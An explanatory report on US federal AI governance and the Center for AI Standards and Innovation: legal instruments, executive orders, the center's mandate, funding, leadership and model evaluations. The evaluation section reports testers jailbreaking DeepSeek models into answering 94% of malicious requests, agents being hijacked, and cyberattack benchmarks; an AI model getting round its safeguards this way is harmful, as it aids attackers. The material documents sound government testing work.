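# Federal AI governance in the United States and the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

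## Who oversees AI in the federal government, and with what powers

Many United States federal agencies share oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), and none is in charge of all of it. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and no federal law requires a company to get a licence before it builds or releases a powerful model. Instead, presidents have issued executive orders, regulators have applied older statutes to new products, and some leading companies have let government staff test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does part of that testing. Its official name since autumn 2026 is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST is the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical guidance.

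A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it can lose that label within months as the technology advances. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. An *evaluation* is a structured test in which testers give a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and score what it manages to do. A *pre-deployment evaluation* takes place before the developer releases the model to the public. The legal instrument behind an evaluation determines whether anyone can hold back a model because of a bad result.

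### What each instrument can do

A **statute** has the most force. Congress passes it, the president normally signs it, and it can bind companies, individuals, states and federal agencies. The most important statute for the vocabulary of this subject is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 (the legal database CounselStack reproduces it with its history). The Act organises federal research, directs NIST to write voluntary AI guidance and contains a definition of AI that later presidents have used. It places no safety duties on the companies that build AI.

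An agency issues a **regulation** under power granted by statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. The rule binds private parties, but only in the field Congress assigned to the agency. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can set requirements for AI inside a medical device because Congress gave it authority over medical devices, but it cannot regulate a program that drafts contracts. Applying an old statute to a new technology has become riskier for agencies since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

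**Executive orders** get most of the news coverage in AI policy, and people easily overestimate their power. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* describes them as directives from the president to officials within the executive branch. The *President Donald Trump Executive Order Tracker*, from the lobbying firm Blank Rome Government Relations, explains that the Constitution does not mention them and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Their legal effect therefore varies from case to case. An agency must carry out an order as far as existing law allows, but the order alone does not require a private company to do anything.

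The closing provisions of a presidential order show how limited its power is. President Donald Trump's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), for example, is subject to applicable law and to the money Congress has provided, and it creates no right that a party could enforce against the government in court. An outsider who sees an agency miss a deadline under such an order therefore cannot sue on the basis of the order itself.

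The one important exception is that an order can use powers over companies that a statute already gives the president. The standard example is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. President Joe Biden used it in October 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. But a later president can revoke an order by signing another.

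A **budget-office memorandum** comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its instructions bind agencies and affect companies indirectly, when a government customer starts asking for new documents or contract terms.

A **contract** binds only those who sign it, but it gives an agency fairly strong power over them. The agency can refuse to pay a supplier that breaks the terms, or end the deal, without a new law. Testing agreements between the government and AI developers are weaker than purchasing contracts, since a company that declines to sign loses no sale. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did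 not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company.

The last item on the list is the **voluntary standard**, a published technical practice that nobody has to follow. It becomes compulsory only when an item higher on the list refers to it, for example a purchasing contract that requires the supplier to follow NIST's guidance. Most of what NIST and CAISI write about AI is in this category.

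### The agencies

The table below lists the bodies with the largest roles in federal AI policy. The last column shows whom each body can compel to act under its ordinary powers.

| Body | Role in AI | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Drafts AI policy and oversees the AI Action Plan | Nobody directly |
| Office of Management and Budget | Tells agencies how to use and buy AI | Federal agencies |
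| Commerce Department and NIST | NIST writes voluntary guidance; Commerce also controls chip exports | Exporters, through Commerce |
| CAISI | Tests frontier models by agreement with developers | Nobody |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Leads classified testing of models' cyber capability | Operators of national security systems |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian government networks and helps infrastructure operators | Civilian federal agencies |
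| Energy Department | Runs the national laboratories and their AI research | Its laboratories and contractors |
| Federal Trade Commission | Sues over unfair or deceptive practices, AI products included | Most businesses |
| Sector regulators | Apply existing law to AI in medicine, finance, transport and other fields | Companies in their field |

CAISI and the NSA, which have the closest technical view of frontier models, have no general power to compel developers. The Federal Trade Commission and the sector regulators can compel companies, but under statutes that Congress wrote to address other problems.

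The Energy Department's role is more research than oversight. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the energy secretary is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one system for AI-driven research, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Fifteen federal agencies are part of the programme, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

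Responsibility has also been shifting towards the security agencies and the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in the June 2026 order on frontier models. The NSA leads the task on classified benchmarks, and the Treasury leads the two on a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats and a framework for companies to disclose their models. NIST has a supporting role in only one task, and the list does not mention CAISI.

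On 4 October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). A group this senior can settle disputes between departments quickly, but any power over private companies would have to come from a statute.

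### Policy from October 2023 to September 2026

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its summary in the policy database AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, covers topics ranging from the safety and security of AI systems to privacy, discrimination, job disruption and the government's own use of AI. Around the same time, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

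Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The AI Action Plan was delivered a day late, on 23 July 2025. It has three pillars, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House science office led the drafting and received more than 10,000 public comments, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). Much of the plan aims to remove obstacles for AI companies, but it also calls on the government to be at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, which gave CAISI's testing a place in the new policy. The plan has no legal force of its own, so its effect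 depends on whether agencies use their existing powers to carry out the actions it lists.

Trump signed three executive orders to go with it that month. One bars the government from using AI models with ideological bias, according to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The other two speed up federal permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI technology.

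In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to work against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. Its opening section credits the removal of federal barriers with "trillions of dollars of investments across the country" (Federal Register, 2025).

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 moved the government back towards examining models before their release. It calls for developers to voluntarily give security agencies access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A model is covered if its cyber capability passes a classified threshold. Three days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models.

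According to the Congressional Research Service, federal attention has shifted from AI safety, such as making systems act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. The methods have changed less, and still include voluntary tests, partnerships with industry, and agencies' existing powers. Some tasks in the June 2026 order resemble tasks in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That requirement fits poorly with a voluntary policy, and a company that knows of it may feel pressure to accept when the same government invites it to participate.

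On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with AI companies and Executive Order 14434, on terminology. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Over these three years, anything that rested on an executive order alone lasted only as long as the president who wanted it was in office. The statutory definition of AI did not change. Biden's order and Trump's January 2025 order both used it, and the terminology order uses it again under another name.

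### Executive Order 14434 and "super intelligence"

The new name became policy about a week after Trump tried it out in a speech at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. After the speech, he asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) argues that today's leading systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that the old name undersells them.

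To the maximum extent the law permits, executive departments and agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and presidential actions keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

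The order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That section describes a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition doesn't test how capable the system is. It includes spam filters and programs that screen loan applications, so federal web pages may now properly use the new term for either.

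Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out before the order was signed that the phrase already had another meaning. Researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence", in one word, for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities across nearly every field. The use of "SI" in a federal document does not imply that such a system exists.

Agencies have mostly complied, with gaps. The Energy Department issued guidance on 14 October 2026 that exempts content it had already published (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies*). The State Department extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). NIST posted a notice that it was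 updating its communications. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on government pages. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

The order does not bind anyone outside the executive branch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with an order that keeps the term "artificial intelligence" in use at state agencies. Trump wrote on 27 October that he wanted the old term removed from relevant documents "and everything else", and he has called people who still use it "the enemy". He has not explained how he would enforce the change outside the federal agencies.

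Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, expects companies to have to keep track of two terms, with "SI" in federal agency papers and "AI" in statutes, state laws, contracts and their own policies. The terms may refer to the same systems in one document and to different systems in another. For now, the borrowed definition keeps that risk small within the federal government.

A new statutory definition could make it larger. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit legislative language for a federal definition of super intelligence, including possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Wiley Rein lists the 2020 Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the authorisations for NIST's standards work among the laws the proposal might affect. Replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term throughout the code would change nothing of substance if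 only the name changed, but if Congress reserved the new term for systems near or above human ability, ordinary AI would drop out of every provision that relies on the present definition.

Only Congress can make either change, and it may not want to. Giella reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has guaranteed that Congress will not use "SI" for AI in general starting in 2027. That is one member's forecast, but it shows that a proposal would meet opposition.

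The 60 days ran out on 28 November 2026, and no proposal had appeared publicly by early December. Kratsios may have sent one privately, since Wiley Rein and Dickey both describe a duty to submit the language and neither mentions a duty to publish it.

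## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation: mandate, money and leadership

CAISI has had three official names since the Commerce Department announced it in November 2023. Its mandate changed with the second name but hardly changed with the third. No statute sets out its duties, so the secretary of commerce can reshape the center by announcement.

### From safety institute to CAISI

In the week that Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Department of Commerce (2023) said it would set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, above all by evaluating the most advanced models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

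Under Kelly, the institute signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with similar bodies abroad. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that Kelly left on 5 February 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order about two weeks earlier, along with the assignments the institute existed to support.

For the next four months it was unclear what the new administration wanted from the institute, which had no part in an AI summit in Paris early that year. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a plan to rename the institute and a draft press release that left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Speaking about the institute at an awards ceremony on 27 May, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people wanted somewhere to find out whether anyone had checked a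 model, and added, "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

A week later, on 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The charge is strange because this body had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone.

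### The two mandates compared

The statement gave CAISI six tasks. The table sets them against the institute's tasks in the 2023 announcement.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards |
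| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models; give researchers environments for studying emerging risks and known impacts | Lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Foreign AI | No task | Assess adversaries' systems, their spread, and any backdoors or covert influence in them |
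| Outside partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry first, as its main point of contact in government |
| Other agencies | Support the Commerce Department's duties under Biden's order | Develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office |
| Other countries | Align work with similar institutes in allied countries | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and seek US dominance of standards |

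The most important change for AI safety is in the testing row. The 2025 text directs CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as three examples. The examples are not exhaustive, but they indicate the department's priorities. Biased hiring software would have counted as a "known impact" under the 2023 text but has no obvious place in the new one. The word "demonstrable" also makes it harder to justify work on dangers that researchers expect from future systems but cannot yet produce in a test.

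Observers disagreed at the time about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and credited support from both parties. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie is right about the testing of American frontier models, which stayed voluntary and within NIST. But Carvao's reading fits the rest of the center's tasks better. Two of the six concern foreign systems and international competition, which the 2023 announcement did not mention, and the duty towards other governments changed from aligning with them to resisting their rules.

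### The autumn 2026 name and the five focus areas

The center's third name came into use soon after the terminology order of 29 September 2026. By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general page on AI "Super intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the center's new name on 12 October. The order almost certainly caused the change, since no statute fixed the center's name.

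The center's work stayed the same on paper. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Under the earlier text, CAISI was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which maintains the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, while the current text mentions only "NIST staff".

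A better guide to priorities is a set of slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee in March. They give CAISI five focus areas:

- support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shape the international environment in favour of American AI
- track competition between the United States and China
- support the secure deployment of American AI
- protect American AI from adversaries

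Only the fourth is close to what the safety institute did, and three of the five are about other countries. Later slides give examples of the work. On adoption, NIST and the White House science office were holding roundtables about what keeps hospitals, schools and financial firms from using AI. On China, CAISI was running quick evaluations of new Chinese models. On protection, it was planning guidelines to help developers guard against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model.

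The slides also describe CAISI as the "central hub" for model testing across the government. CAISI set up and chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members come from the departments of homeland security, energy and defence, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce provides expertise that CAISI lacks, for example in biology, and passes findings to the agencies that can use them. CAISI soon lost its central position, at least formally, when the June 2026 order put the NSA in charge of the classified benchmarks.

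### What CAISI cannot do

Because CAISI works only by agreement, it cannot delay or block a release, fine anyone, or make a developer hand over a model or fix a weakness.

The Commerce Department has compulsory powers, and it used them in June 2026. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios describes the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other AI companies. The controls rested on the secretary's authority over exports, which CAISI does not share.

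Lutnick's 2025 statement says that CAISI will coordinate with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Developers therefore have reason to care about a voluntary test both because CAISI may find a flaw they missed and because the result may reach an office that can restrict the product. The second possibility could also make them more wary of volunteering.

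### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, the year that ended on 30 September (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). It had provided the same amount in fiscal 2024 just to get the institute started, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. The budget has stayed at about its start-up level while the models, and the list of things to test them for, have grown.

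CAISI's funding is about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to an Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

CAISI's workload would be heavy even for a larger body. The AI Action Plan names NIST in more than 25 of its 90-odd recommended actions. According to the March slides, CAISI's share includes evaluating American and Chinese models, testing how well AI agents resist attack, writing guidelines for other evaluators and contributing to security standards for AI data centres.

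NIST's page on the center gives no staff number, but the Associated Press calls the center "tiny" and says it has lost people. If one technical expert costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the $10 million budget covers roughly 40 at most. That would leave nothing for computing time, which is expensive when testing a frontier model takes thousands of attempts. Hiring also appears to be a problem. The March slides include a question for the advisory committee about how NIST can recruit talented AI researchers faster.

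CAISI makes up part of the shortfall through research and data agreements with outside groups, including the evaluation organisation METR, the think tank RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities. The agreements give it private test sets and data that it would otherwise have to build or buy. More than 290 other organisations are involved through NIST's AI Consortium.

By August 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A developer has practical reasons to want a competent federal tester, since it would rather deal with one office than several and can cite a government test when customers ask about safety. The request is still notable because OpenAI has an interest in how strict the tests are.

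### The directors of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but Burns was out within days. Accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started the job. According to the department, as reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through the hiring process when officials selected someone else. A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

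MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns as director after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House forced Burns out because of those ties four days after the start date. Burns's LinkedIn profile publicly listed a technical post at Anthropic from December 2024.

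Having worked at Anthropic was a liability at the time because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The government would not have a former Anthropic employee run the testing center, even though the NSA was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model. There is a reasonable argument for excluding such a person, because a director who had just left one developer would be testing a former employer and its competitors. However, the people who know most about evaluating frontier models often learned it at the companies that build them, so a strict rule against such ties would leave few candidates.

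Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had a long career in government science and no obvious tie to a frontier developer. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department's April announcement, as Mitchell reports it, had introduced Fall simply as the next director.

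Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting director of CAISI. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had taken over NIST on 30 June, three weeks before Fall's resignation became public. Commerce said in July that it expected to name a new CAISI director in the coming weeks, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center still had no permanent leader.

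CAISI's acting director also runs all of NIST, so he can spend only part of his week on CAISI. He is less able than a permanent head to promise a company how CAISI will treat its models a year from now, and CAISI depends on such promises for access to models.

### The White House and CAISI's independence

On 12 October 2026 Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to AI decision-making in the White House. Six months earlier, according to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center.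 That would have been around April, the month of the Burns affair.

In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two reports agree on the direction of the change but leave its form uncertain. A formal transfer would at least produce a document showing who supervises whom, while an informal arrangement gives outsiders no way to tell who can ask for changes to a CAISI report before it is released.

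Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicize technical judgements on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons. They also feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. Critics are concerned about incentives, and their case is fairly strong. The administration wants American AI to dominate world markets, and promoting its adoption is among CAISI's focus areas. A bad result for a leading American model would reflect badly on both efforts, and the evaluators would now be supervised by the people with the most to lose politically.

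CAISI was never very independent, though. It has always belonged to NIST, which answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. If the reports about Burns are right, the White House was already deciding in April who could lead the center. CAISI's main protections were NIST's reputation as a measurement agency with little stake in the results and its own distance from political leaders, much of which the new reporting line removes.

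Supporters of the move say that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved, according to a CNBC report cited by PYMNTS. That work is close to CAISI's specialty, and a powerful supporter could help the office get included. More money is less certain, because the White House can request a larger budget but only Congress can provide it.

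The new arrangement does not fully explain why CAISI has gone quiet. Members of Congress were already asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its evaluations, two months before the first reports of the move. CAISI still publishes guidance. In early December, NIST was taking comments until 22 February 2027 on one of the center's drafts, about measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

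### The House bill to write CAISI into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the center by statute. The bipartisan bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. If the bill became law, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the center or change its basic duties without Congress.

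The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Congress would still have to fund this through separate appropriations bills, which often provide less than the authorised amount. Even the full $20 million a year would be only twice the center's current budget and about a quarter of its British counterpart's.

Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient", arguing that it was too small for the responsibilities the center would have. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, which would have given CAISI somewhat more funding than its British counterpart. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needs, and predicted a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also supported a higher number but did not want the question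 to endanger the bill.

The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, acknowledged that the right number was unclear, and withdrew that amendment too. The cap could matter as much as the money, since extra funds do little if the center cannot hire enough people to run its tests. The unanimous vote shows that both parties want CAISI to exist, but the committee has not yet settled how large it should be.

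Obernolte also has a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would codify the center and override many state AI laws. This gives CAISI a second route into statute, but it also ties the center to the much harder argument over overriding state laws.

The bill does not appear to have become law. In late November, NIST's page still used the "Super Intelligence" name rather than the bill's. After the committee vote, the bill still needs approval from the full House and the Senate, and the president's signature. An earlier attempt in 2024 stalled after committees in both chambers approved bills to authorise the AI Safety Institute. If the current bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

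## How the center tests models, and what its evaluations found

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased. The public has seen few of the results. The five main reports CAISI published between September 2025 and July 2026 all examine Chinese models and include American models only for comparison.

### The testing agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements on 29 August 2024, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Each memorandum of understanding provided for access to new models before and after release and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

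CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The new terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but CAISI did not explain what had changed (Desmarais, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies now give the government more or less access than in 2024.

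On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of frontier developers with such agreements to five. By 11 May the link to the announcement led to an error page, and it later led to CAISI's general website (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The Commerce Department gave no explanation. The agreements probably remained in effect, since two people familiar with CAISI's work said in July that it was still testing frontier models (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

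### A test from start to finish

To test an unreleased model, CAISI needs access from the developer. OpenAI, for example, said it had provided GPT-5.5 for national security testing before the public release. For its published comparisons, CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the companies kept control of the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. CAISI needs no agreement to test an *open-weight* model, because the developer has put the weights online. CAISI downloads them and runs the model on its own cloud servers.

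The next step is to decide which safeguards to leave on. Developers of commercial models usually train the model to refuse some requests and add separate software that screens questions and answers. They frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With the safeguards on, a tester may mistake a refusal for inability and underestimate what the model can do for someone who bypasses them.

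Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the interagency TRAINS taskforce gives CAISI regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters most for weapons questions because the correct answers may be secret.

The tests mainly cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. In most cyber tests, the model works as an agent with software tools and a limit on how much text it can read and write. Some tasks are hacking puzzles. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to real attacks. It contains 41 recent flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the model has to turn each one into the most powerful attack it can. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20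 hours to complete.

CAISI tests models on biology with a private set of sensitive questions. It records how often a model answers and in how much detail, but it doesn't check whether the answers are right. The scores therefore measure the model's safeguards and provide little evidence of how much it would help someone make a weapon.

The developer and the participating agencies then receive the findings, and the developer decides whether to fix a weakness, add a safeguard or release the model unchanged. The process seems to have worked in one case from OpenAI, which said in September 2025 that its engagement with NIST had yielded insights into two novel vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported.

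More recent evidence is less encouraging. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that are classified or that the companies chose not to mention, but the documents give customers no sign that its tests made a difference.

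CAISI's results do not seem to have much influence inside the government either. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls of June 2026 forced the company to take it offline. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the test results mattered little.

### The first reports on DeepSeek and Kimi

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber.

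The difference in safeguards was much larger. CAISI's testers tried a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model then responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When it worked as an agent, it was also much easier to hijack than the American models were. In a test of political content, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

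CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its scores were slightly better than that summary implies. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, it solved 50.5% of tasks, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5. But on Cybench, another hacking test, it only matched DeepSeek V3.1 at 40%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

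When CAISI asked Kimi politically sensitive questions in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The figure was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so testing the model only in English would miss most of the censorship.

### The reports of 2026

CAISI published evaluations of three more models in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July. The table gives some scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI, and Mythos Preview is a restricted-access model from Anthropic.

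| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | no score | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
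| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones in science and mathematics, where the benchmarks have become too easy to separate strong models. The Chinese models are far behind on hacking and on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built.

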